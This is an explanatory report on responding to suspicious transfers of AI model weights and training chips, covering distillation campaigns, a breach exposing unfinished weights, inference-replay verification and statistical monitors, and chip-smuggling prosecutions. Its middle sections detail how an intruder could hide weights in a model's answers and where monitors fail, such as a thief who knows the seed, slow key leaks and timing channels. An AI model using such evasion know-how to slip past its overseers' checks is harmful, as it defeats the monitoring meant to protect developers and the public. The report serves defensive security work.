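# Responding to suspicious transfers of AI model weights and training compute

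## What is transferred, and who can see it

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Training compute is the processing used to train a model. It comes from chips that the developer owns or rents, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Companies transfer both every day for ordinary reasons. For example, a developer copies weights to a second data centre, a distributor ships servers to Malaysia, or a start-up rents a few thousand processors for a month. A small number of these transfers are thefts or breaches of export law, and they look much like the rest to outsiders. A company or government that suspects an illegal transfer has to decide whether to stop it, often quickly and with poor information.

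A transfer of model weights or training compute takes one of three forms. Someone may copy a weight file out of the system that holds it, which security engineers call exfiltration if it is unauthorised. Someone may ship chips, or servers built around them, to a buyer, which is a diversion if the real buyer or country differs from the declared one. Or a provider may rent computing power to a customer, who uses the chips while they stay in the provider's data centre.

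### Weights, chips and rented computing

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) describes weights as massive matrices that developers keep mostly in the specialised facilities where they train and run models. In May 2025, some copies were still on researchers' own laptops. The file size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter reduces it to 500 gigabytes, with some loss of quality.

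Making that file takes far more hardware than using it. California's frontier-AI law of 2025 counts a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the generation launched in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and large runs get perhaps 40% of that in practice. At this rate, a run of 10^26 operations occupies about 29,000 chips for a hundred days, or some 3,600 servers with eight chips each. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, can be done with far fewer chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold the 2-terabyte file, and four eight-chip servers leave some room to spare. Serving millions of users would take many more, but a thief who wants only to use the model needs roughly a thousandth of the chips that its developer needed to train it.

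What a defender can undo differs just as sharply. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and nobody can recall the copy, because its holder can make more. Thiergart points out that the holder can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release, and that the developer loses any say over who uses the model and for what. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, notes that weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them. The defender's one advantage, according to the study, is that weights are a discrete file, which a company can gather on a few secured servers, whereas know-how is scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

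A chip can be in only one place at a time, and officers who find a smuggled one can seize it. Rented access is even easier to end, because the provider keeps the chips and can close the account. But whoever trained a model on smuggled or rented chips still has the model after the chips are seized or the account is closed. Ending access also doesn't undo charges already incurred. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites work by Google's incident responders on "LLMJacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access.

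### Who sees a transfer

| Party | What it can observe | What it can stop | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's security team | Traffic leaving its servers, log-ins, file reads, requests from customers | An outgoing connection, a credential, a customer account | Where a copy goes once it is outside |
| Cloud provider | Who pays, how many chips a tenant uses and for how long, how much data moves | A tenant's access, a new order for capacity | Usually the content of the tenant's work, and sometimes who stands behind the tenant |
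| Chip maker and distributors | Orders, the declared buyer, the delivery address, later requests for support | A sale, a delivery, servicing | Resale after delivery |
| Customs | Declared goods, value and consignee, and the crate itself if an officer opens it | A shipment at the border | The buyer behind the consignee |
| Export regulator | Licence applications, export filings, tips, other agencies' intelligence | A licence, or a company's right to receive controlled goods | Most sales that need no licence |
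| Bank | Payer, payee, amount, stated purpose | A payment | The goods or computing that the money buys |

In the United States the export regulator is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department.

Most of the parties in the table see some part of a chip shipment. The distributor knows the address and the bank knows who paid, but neither knows whether the servers are still in that building six months later. Pooling this information is slow, but several people have a chance to notice something and act on it. A weight file crosses a border with no crate, invoice or customs declaration, so the developer's security team and whoever hosts the machines may be the only people in a position to see it leave. Rented computing falls between the two. The provider sees a good deal and the bank sees the payment, but the regulator sees almost nothing unless the provider reports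 it.

Whoever notices a suspicious transfer can respond in four ways. They can block it, either by refusing it or by stopping it partway. They can delay it, holding it for a limited time while someone reviews it and decides whether to release or refuse it. They can allow a monitored release, in which the transfer goes ahead under observation or on condition that the recipient reports what happens next. They can also trace it, which means establishing where the goods or the copy are, and who has them, after they have gone.

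How much each response achieves depends on what is being transferred. A delay protects a weight file only if it takes effect before a usable copy gets out. Upload caps, which limit how much data may leave a protected system in a given time, are based on this idea. Tracing a chip can allow officers to seize it, whereas tracing a weight file can identify the thief and support a prosecution or sanctions, but the thief may still have the file.

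### Distillation

Politicians and newspapers often use "model theft" to describe distillation, which involves no copying of a weight file. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, with its own weights, on the answers of an existing one. The developer sends the existing model questions in bulk through its application programming interface (API), the channel that customers' software uses, and turns the replies into training data. This produces an imitation of the behaviour that the questions drew out, whereas a thief who copies the weight file gets the original model, including any abilities its developer chose not to offer the public. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged in an April 2026 memorandum that the copiers cannot replicate the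 full capabilities of the American systems and instead sell similar models more cheaply.

The main official account is the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory issued in September. The three US agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique. American companies use it too. Moon (2026) reports in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* that Elon Musk has admitted his company xAI trained models on OpenAI's output. The agencies object to the scale and concealment of the Chinese campaigns. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) over millions of requests since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.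 The agencies say the companies share bulk-bought premium subscriptions among teams of developers and get round bans on customers in China through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocks one route, automated systems switch to another. Anthropic has published its own count of 16 million exchanges over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Uren (2026) in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*.

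No court has tested these accusations, and some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period had ended and more than half a year after R1 came out. Later revisions of V3 may account for part of the mismatch. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had put online for anyone to download. The developers' own disclosures support the broad claim, but these points are a reason for caution about the particulars.

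Distillation also calls for different defences. The evidence is in how customers behave. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that hit their maximum usage almost at once. Outside parties sometimes notice first. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek drawing large volumes of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. A provider that suspects distillation can also make the data less useful while the transfer continues, which a developer cannot do when its weights are leaving its network. The agencies behind the warning suggest limiting the reasoning that a model displays, varying its answers, or quietly sending the customer to a weaker model.

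Official findings of "extraction" do not necessarily mean that anyone took a weight file. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. That conclusion is about capabilities, which a rival can extract through the API without taking the weights.

### The public record

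Few cases of stolen weights are public, while chip diversion has led to a series of prosecutions. Some weights have leaked, such as those of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, but the best-known criminal case over AI secrets involved other material. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Thiergart describes the stolen material as more than 500 documents on chip design.

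A recent incident at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs and customises models for more than 10,000 customers, did involve weights. On 6 October 2026 the company discovered that intruders were using its internal credentials. On 23 October attackers hit an outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines. Greig reports that the next day they went through that provider to reach the machines and run their own workload. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the company's bulletin, says the data reached in the two breaches included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. Fireworks had reported no sign that anyone had touched model data in its first bulletin, on 9 October, and mentioned the weights in an update a month later.

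Accounts differ on which breach exposed the partly built models. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that it was the first. If so, the company's initial inquiry missed the exposure. One customer, the software company Notion, learned of the incident on 2 November but heard only on 6 November that intruders might have reached its data. By then it had deleted everything it kept with Fireworks, which was sensible but could not affect any copy already made. The weights were unfinished, and investigators attribute the attack to a criminal group that wanted money, so the case is very different from a foreign state taking a frontier model. But it shows that a victim can need weeks to work out what an intruder reached, and that a model's owner can be two companies removed from the machine that holds it.

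In April 2026 a group of senators wrote to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), the senators asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had a policy of telling the government about security threats. They also asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights, in a question quoted by Axios (*Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, has also sent letters to AI companies. He had already pressed witnesses about distillation at an April hearing on Chinese efforts to acquire frontier AI (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing*, 2026).

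What outsiders know of developers' defences suggests that they are inadequate, even though the list of thefts is short. RAND grades the protection of weights on five levels. In Thiergart's summary, level 3 is meant to stop advanced criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 a state that has made the company a priority target. The Financial Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* (2026) reported in December that reviews had found both companies' protection insufficient against sophisticated attacks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), relaying that investigation, gives their grade as level 3 or below. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its measures would not stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the level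 required.

The public record doesn't show whether thefts of model weights have been rare, have gone unnoticed, or have been kept quiet by the victims. Copying a file leaves the original in place, companies have commercial reasons not to disclose a breach, and a state that stole a model would be unlikely to announce it. Smuggled chips, by contrast, have serial numbers and leave a trail of invoices and customs filings, and much of that paperwork becomes public when prosecutors bring a case.

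The evidence on chips therefore differs from the evidence on weights. For chips, there are court files that describe actual schemes, with names, routes and sums of money. Many of the claims are still only charges, and the files cover only schemes that investigators caught, so they don't show what share got through. For weights, there are laboratory tests, expert ratings and calculations of the sort above, with hardly any incidents to check them against. A developer setting an alarm on outgoing traffic therefore has to guess how often a real theft occurs. An alert may justify an immediate shutdown if the guess is one transfer in a thousand, but at one in ten million it is almost certainly a false alarm, such as an engineer moving a backup.

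## Detecting weights leaving a data centre

A thief who has broken into a developer's network still has to find the weight file, read it and get a copy out, and each step can leave a trace. For example, an account may read weight storage when no training or serving job needs it. Someone may create a credential shortly before a large read. A server may send far more data than it did last week, or send it to an address it has never contacted. Someone may plug a portable drive into a machine that can read the weights.

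These signals are most useful where company rules leave few innocent explanations for them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) recommends credentials that expire quickly, separate roles for training and serving, a log of every restored backup, and a block on copying to personal storage. A single restored backup is worth a phone call if nobody on the serving side normally restores backups, but it means little in a research cluster where engineers move checkpoints (saved copies of a model) all day.

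Some thefts would look normal even under strict rules. An intruder using a developer's valid credentials can send a whole checkpoint to outside storage, and the log will record an authorised user taking a permitted action. Rinberg and colleagues also point to encrypted backups. A thief who takes the encrypted file from a poorly guarded backup service then needs only the key from the main system, and the key is far too small to register as unusual traffic.

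### When the answers carry the weights

None of these signals helps much if the intruder controls an inference server and sends the weights out inside the model's own answers. The intruder alters the answers to carry pieces of the weight file, and an accomplice with a customer account collects the pieces. This is a form of steganography, which means hiding a message in ordinary-looking data. The server already holds the weights in memory, so nobody has to open the weight store, and it normally sends data to customers all over the world. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that inference providers' traffic is often hundreds of gigabytes a day, so the intruder can send a lot of data without exceeding the usual volume. A developer can close most other outgoing connections, but it can't close this one without shutting down the service.

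*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) was an early proposal to check whether outgoing data reads like natural language. It suggested that a small language model could measure the perplexity of everything leaving the inference servers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Formally, it is the exponential of the cross-entropy, the model's average surprise per token. Ordinary answers should score low and encoded weights high, so the developer could block or flag data with high scores.

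Such a filter was attractive because it didn't have to be accurate. Karvonen calculated that even if 100 megabytes of flagged output got out every day, a thief would need 20,000 days to move 2 terabytes. The developer could therefore tolerate many false alarms. Images and audio were harder to filter, because a small text model can't judge them directly.

The proposal assumed that thieves would find it extremely hard to make terabytes of weights look like natural language. Rinberg and colleagues, who include Karvonen, think a capable thief could do it. They cite a 2002 theorem which implies that, if ordinary cryptography is sound, then for any practical test there are hidden messages that it flags hardly more often than innocent text. A developer can't rely on spotting hidden data by its style, but it can limit how much choice a server has over its answers, because a server with no choice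 can't hide anything in them.

### Replaying answers on a trusted server

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 152,000 entries in the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The software then draws one token at random, favouring those with higher scores. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which answer an honest server should have given, and rule out thousands of others that might read just as well.

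Inference verification uses this fact. In the version that Rinberg and colleagues propose, it runs as follows:

1. The gateway between the inference servers and the customers records every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and code. It writes them to a log that nobody can alter later.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of these records. The intruder must have no way to predict which ones, or the stolen data will travel in the others.
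3. The verification server runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and the recorded answer, and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
4. It compares that token with the recorded one and scores the recorded token by how likely an honest server was to produce it. It flags tokens that score too low, and the security team reviews serious discrepancies.

In the third step, the verification server reads the recorded answer instead of writing a new one. If it wrote its own and chose "big" where the original had "large", every later token would follow from a different sentence and the comparison would be useless. Reading is also faster, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel. Rinberg and colleagues say this is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating them one by one.

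Honest servers aren't perfectly repeatable, so the replay can't just be a check for identical tokens. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. If a chip kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice would leave 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In a data centre, the order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many customers' requests the chip is handling together. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, vary further because the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token is drawn when two are nearly tied.

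Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found that more than 98% of tokens still matched when the original run and the replay shared a seed. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three candidates. The thief can hide data only in this small amount of normal variation, which careless replay increases. The researchers also planted small faults in the models, such as a slight change in how randomly the software chose tokens. When they treated differences between two generations of Nvidia chip as normal, their standard score couldn't detect the smallest faults in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the replay used the same chip type and software as the original, the score could detect those faults from a few thousand tokens. A developer with a mixed fleet of chips should therefore replay each answer on the same kind of hardware that produced it.

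### How much a thief could still leak

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chat logs and answers of up to 500 tokens. They calculated the most information that any thief could send using only tokens the verifier would accept. A position where the verifier would accept *n* tokens can carry log₂ *n* bits, so one acceptable token carries no information and two carry one bit. Without any verification, all 152,000 tokens are available and each position can carry about 17 bits.

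The verifier sorts tokens into three classes. A token is safe if noise in honest inference could plausibly have produced it. An implausible token is suspicious if it was among the model's highest-scoring candidates, and dangerous if it was not. With the cut-off at the top eight candidates, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the best-protected case the paper highlights, the most a thief could send fell to less than 0.5% of what a free choice of tokens would allow, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. In the paper's example, where a provider sends out about a terabyte a day and the model is also a terabyte, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one, and by then the model may have lost much of its value.

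The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper has two figures for it. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or one honest token in a hundred, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or one in ten thousand. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the lower figure. If false alarms were independent, an honest 500-token answer would have about a 5% chance of triggering at least one at the lower rate, and a more than 99% chance at the higher rate.

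A 200-fold slowdown also doesn't guarantee a long delay, because the delay depends on how fast the thief could have leaked the weights without the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues convert the 0.5% ceiling into roughly 0.1 bit per token and apply it to a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. The cluster could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to move a 1-terabyte model in under three days. Without verification, it could do so in about twenty minutes.

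In this worst case, every chip is busy and the attacker controls every answer. Cankaya and colleagues are concerned with treaties, under which the data centre's operator might itself be cheating. A thief who controlled 1% of the servers would need more than 200 days. Still, a developer can't quote "200 times slower" as a safety margin without also working out how many tokens its servers produce.

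Cankaya and colleagues would prefer to eliminate the honest mismatches. Inference can already give bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and batch size are fixed, and they point to software DeepSeek released in 2026 that does this in a large commercial model, reportedly with little loss of speed. The verifier could then require an exact match, and the ceiling would fall towards zero. But Karvonen and colleagues expect many real services to keep mixing chip types and custom software, so verifiers will probably have to tolerate some noise for a while.

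### Evidence from many answers

Rinberg and colleagues give each token a score but leave the developer to decide how many bad scores should trigger an alarm. If the alarm goes off at the first dangerous token, a patient thief can avoid it by sending only tokens that don't look dangerous on their own. Tightening the rule to catch the thief will eventually cause false alarms from harmless noise, because a busy service produces so many tokens.

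*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) combines weak evidence from many answers in an e-process, a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, the monitor multiplies the score by a factor above 1 if the answer contained a suspicious event and below 1 if it didn't. The factors must be chosen so that the score does not grow on average while the server is honest.

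This condition limits false alarms however long the monitoring lasts. Suppose the alarm goes off when the total reaches 200. If more than one honest server in 200 ever reached that total, those servers alone would raise the average above 1, which the condition rules out. The chance that an honest server *ever* sets off the alarm is therefore at most 0.5%. The security team can check the total after every answer without increasing that risk, which is why statisticians call the method anytime-valid. With an ordinary significance test, checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm.

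How much the monitor can detect depends on which event it counts as suspicious. Counting every answer that contains a mismatch is nearly useless, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead use the gap between the two leading tokens in the draw. When the two were almost tied, honest servers' tokens differed from the replay 10% to 40% of the time. When one was far ahead, they differed less than 0.1% of the time. The monitor therefore records whether an answer contains a mismatch where the gap was wider than a set threshold. It uses seven thresholds, keeps a separate total for each and averages the totals.

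The researchers calibrated it on 250 honest answers from each model. They used half to set the thresholds and the other half to count how often honest answers triggered each event. A count from 125 answers can be too low by chance, so they used a cautious upper estimate of each rate. They allowed a 0.5% chance that any of these estimates was still too low, which brings the overall bound on false alarms to 1%.

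For a single event, the factor is 1 + λ(*A* − *q*). Here *q* is the upper estimate of the honest rate, *A* is 1 if the answer triggered the event and 0 if not, and λ is a stake that the monitor chooses before it has seen the answer. Suppose that honest answers trigger the event at most one time in ten, so *q* is 0.1, and the stake is 5, the highest the method allows for that rate. An answer with the event then multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and an answer without it halves the evidence. For an honest server that triggers the event one time in ten, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, as the condition requires. Nine answers from a dishonest server might go like this:

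| Answer | Suspicious event? | Factor | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 3 | No | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | Yes | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| 5 | No | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 6 | Yes | 5.5 | 20.8 |
| 7 | No | 0.5 | 10.4 |
| 8 | Yes | 5.5 | 57.2 |
| 9 | Yes | 5.5 | 315 |

The alarm goes off at the ninth answer. None of the five suspicious answers would justify an alarm alone, since one in ten answers from an honest server is as suspicious, but five out of nine is far too many. The real monitor varies the stake according to how often suspicious answers have appeared so far, and stakes nothing while that rate is at or below an honest server's. In the tests on honest traffic, the evidence never rose above about 1.2.

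Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor against two simulated thieves. One doesn't know the seed, so it can't tell which token the replay will produce. The other knows the seed and can make its deviations look like normal noise. The researchers assembled 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each setting.

| Model | Honest tokens that differ from the replay | Thief without the seed: median answers before the alarm | Thief with the seed: streams caught at the highest leak tested |
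|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 100% (0.036 bits per token) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 100% (0.047 bits per token) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 1.7% (0.046 bits per token) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0% (0.030 bits per token) |

The monitor detected the thief who lacked the seed in every stream and never raised a false alarm. In the same test, an alarm triggered by the first dangerous token went off on every honest stream and on none of the thief's. The thief's tokens were all among the model's top candidates, so the older classifier classified them as suspicious at worst. Honest random draws sometimes pick a low-ranked token, and a mismatch there counts as dangerous. The comparison is a little unfair to Rinberg and colleagues, who never recommended raising an alarm on a single token. The monitor's perfect scores also warrant some caution, because the researchers drew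 all 1,000 streams for each setting from the same pool of 250 answers.

The thief with the seed did much better. The monitor almost never caught this thief on the two mixture-of-experts models, which produce three to four times as many honest mismatches as the other two. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that the way these models route tokens is the cause, but they don't claim to have shown it, since their four models also differ in other respects. On the other two models, the monitor also missed slower leaks. It caught none of the streams from Llama-3.2-3B at 0.007 bits per token.

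A developer can make the harder case less likely by keeping the seed off the inference server. For example, a separate machine could supply random numbers only as the server needs them. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that the maximum leak might fall to around 0.02 bits per token if the seed stays secret and some further conditions hold, though they warn that a thief who picked the right prompts might break the assumptions behind that figure. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that the seed would stay secret once an intruder fully controlled a server.

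Leaks as slow as the ones the monitor missed would delay a thief who wanted terabytes, but they are fast enough to steal small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens to leak, or about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. If that key decrypted a stolen backup, the thief would have the weights without sending them through the answers. Operators should therefore keep backup keys off inference servers, however good the monitoring is.

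The false-alarm guarantee depends on an assumption that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues call calibration transfer, which is that honest answers trigger the events no more often during monitoring than the calibration allowed for. This holds if the prompts, model, chips and software stay the same, but companies change all of these frequently. A software update, or a new group of customers with unusual questions, can make honest answers trigger the events more often and set off the alarm, so the developer has to recalibrate. It also has to be sure that no intruder is present during recalibration, because otherwise the monitor will treat part of the theft as normal.

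The tests also covered only attack streams in which the theft was under way from the start. The monitor sets its stake from the average over all earlier answers, so a theft that began after months of honest traffic would have to raise that average before the evidence began to grow. Restarting the monitor regularly would help, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Costs and gaps

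Replaying traffic takes less computing than producing it. If reading an answer takes a fifth to a third of the computing needed to write it, replaying everything would add roughly 20% to 33% to the total, and replaying one answer in a hundred would add about 0.3% at most. The increase would be larger for long prompts with short answers, where reading already takes most of the computing. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, however large the total traffic. A sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. Replaying may still fail to identify the sampled answers that carry stolen data, as the results for the thief with the seed show.

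The developer also has to store customers' prompts and answers securely and maintain a trusted copy of the full system, ideally with a separate team in charge. The tests so far cover only small and medium-sized open models generating text in the simplest way. Many commercial services speed up generation by having a smaller model draft tokens for the larger one to check. Rinberg and colleagues discuss this method but did not test it, and some forms of it would let a thief hide more of the weights in the model's answers.

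Companies have a commercial reason to pay for replay anyway, because it finds ordinary faults. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that made the company's models worse for weeks before anyone detected it. The drawback for a security team is that a bug may also trigger an alert.

At least one organisation seems to have tried the method. Rinberg and colleagues thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing their scheme "in real-world settings", but they don't say where. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of both papers on replay and of the October paper. This suggests that the company is interested but doesn't establish that it runs such a system. Rinberg and colleagues do attribute one defence to Anthropic, a limit on outgoing traffic that the company described in May 2025.

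Replay tests only the content of a model's answers. An intruder might also signal through the timing of the server's replies or failures that look like hardware faults. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway to suppress such signals in all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. They estimate that faked failures in their 200,000-chip cluster would leak only about a kilobit a day, and that hidden data in the answers is by far the largest remaining leak. But nobody has yet built the gateway in hardware, and the design works only if no other connection leaves the building.

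A thief who walks out with a drive or an insider who copies a checkpoint with valid credentials bypasses all of this, because neither needs the model to answer anything. An insider with enough authority could also tamper with the log, the seed or the verification server, all of which the method assumes are safe. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running several verification servers under independent teams, so that one person can't corrupt them all.

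Replay can also miss copies held by other companies, because a developer can only replay traffic from servers whose logs and seeds it can obtain. Intruders may have reached unfinished models belonging to Fireworks customers, who didn't run the machines that held those models. Unfinished weights on a development machine also may not be serving any customers, which would leave no traffic to replay.

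## Detecting chip shipments bound for a hidden buyer

An exporter of AI chips has the buyer's name and address, can refuse to ship until the buyer answers its questions, and can inspect the servers later. But the buyer may lie. In most known diversion cases, the company that placed the order allegedly had no use for the chips and was buying them for someone in China. The exporter therefore has to check the parts of the buyer's story that are hardest to fake.

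### The usual route

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same three steps in four American prosecutions. A front company buys the hardware from an American supplier, the paperwork lists a buyer who never takes delivery, and a broker in South-East Asia reroutes the shipment to China. The Commerce and Justice departments give a slightly higher count of six investigations, with 17 defendants, in a joint statement quoted in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

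The Houston case is the most reliable account of the route because the defendants pleaded guilty. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024. He then began ordering Nvidia chips from a supplier in North Carolina, using a vacant office suite and a fake address. By May 2025 he had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth. He inspected the first batch in person, described it on the shipping papers as "Computer Servers", and sent it to Singapore and then Hong Kong without a licence. Prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth of chips reached China.

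Prosecutors announced related charges against a New York man at the same time. They accuse him of hiring workers at New Jersey warehouses to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. An undercover agent watched the relabelling on 12 May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million in equipment the next day. A false label helps a smuggler if a customs officer opens the crate, because the officer finds an unfamiliar brand that matches the shipping papers.

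In Florida, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, an estate agency in Tampa, was a front for illegally exporting AI technology. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced conspiracy charges against four people. In California, prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, a technology executive, of smuggling Nvidia servers to China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* puts the alleged value at $300 million.

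### The exporter's checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* on 13 May 2025. It lists 11 red flags and seven due-diligence steps for these schemes. A red flag is a fact about a transaction that requires the seller to inquire further before going ahead. A seller who knows that a violation is about to occur may not proceed, and may not avoid finding out by choosing not to check.

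The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), advised clients that BIS expects companies to take the due-diligence steps for every new customer, even without a red flag. It also said BIS might penalise a violation more heavily if the company had not updated its policies to match.

The table groups the main points of the guidance by the question a seller is trying to answer. A restricted company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

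| Question | Red flags | What BIS advises the seller to do |
|---|---|---|
| Who is buying? | No advanced chips before October 2022, or a sharp increase since; a home address for a bulk order; little or no presence online; an address shared with a blacklisted party | Check the date of incorporation and the business licence; compare the line of business with the order |
| Who owns the buyer? | The seller can't tell where the headquarters or ultimate parent is, or the buyer won't disclose it | Trace ownership to find out whether the buyer is a restricted company |
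| Where will the servers stand? | No known installation address; delivery to a freight forwarder or mail centre; an end user whose address is a law office or virtual office | Get the delivery and installation addresses and a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what |
| Can the site run them? | The data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space | Get written confirmation, then visit or send an independent auditor; look harder at sites of 10 megawatts or more |
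| Who pays? | None | None |

The October 2022 flags are weak evidence by themselves. Restrictions on advanced chips began that month, so a company that started buying afterwards may be buying for one that the rules cut off. But demand for AI chips also rose sharply at about that time, so nearly every honest data-centre operator either bought none before then or buys far more now.

Hao Global would have passed the check on incorporation, because Hsu registered it eight years before the restrictions. Comparing the buyer's business with its order would have been more useful. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that, according to prosecutors, Janford had never completed a property deal. Even a successful estate agency would have no obvious need for data-centre processors. In Hsu's case, a visit to the office would probably have been enough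 to raise suspicion.

Checking a buyer's ownership identifies a foreign subsidiary but can miss a front company with a local owner. One of the men charged alongside the relabelling case was an executive at a Virginia company owned by a Beijing firm, and an ownership search should have revealed that. The same search on Hao Global would have led to a US citizen in Texas.

American front companies may become more attractive as the licensing rules change. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. Hao Global and Janford were both American companies, so sellers will need to check more than where a buyer is registered when it claims the exception.

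Sellers need to check the delivery address separately, because the billing address may be in a different country and says very little about where the chips are going. The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* reports that customers in Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's billings in one quarter. A minister told Singapore's parliament in February 2025 that goods physically delivered there made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. Much of this gap comes from ordinary business, since multinationals often pay through a regional office.

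Goods delivered to a correct address may still be sent on. In a Los Angeles case, the shipping documents listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. They appeared valid when the goods left because, according to prosecutors, neither destination then required a licence. The exporter therefore has to ask where the servers will be installed and whether that building can run them.

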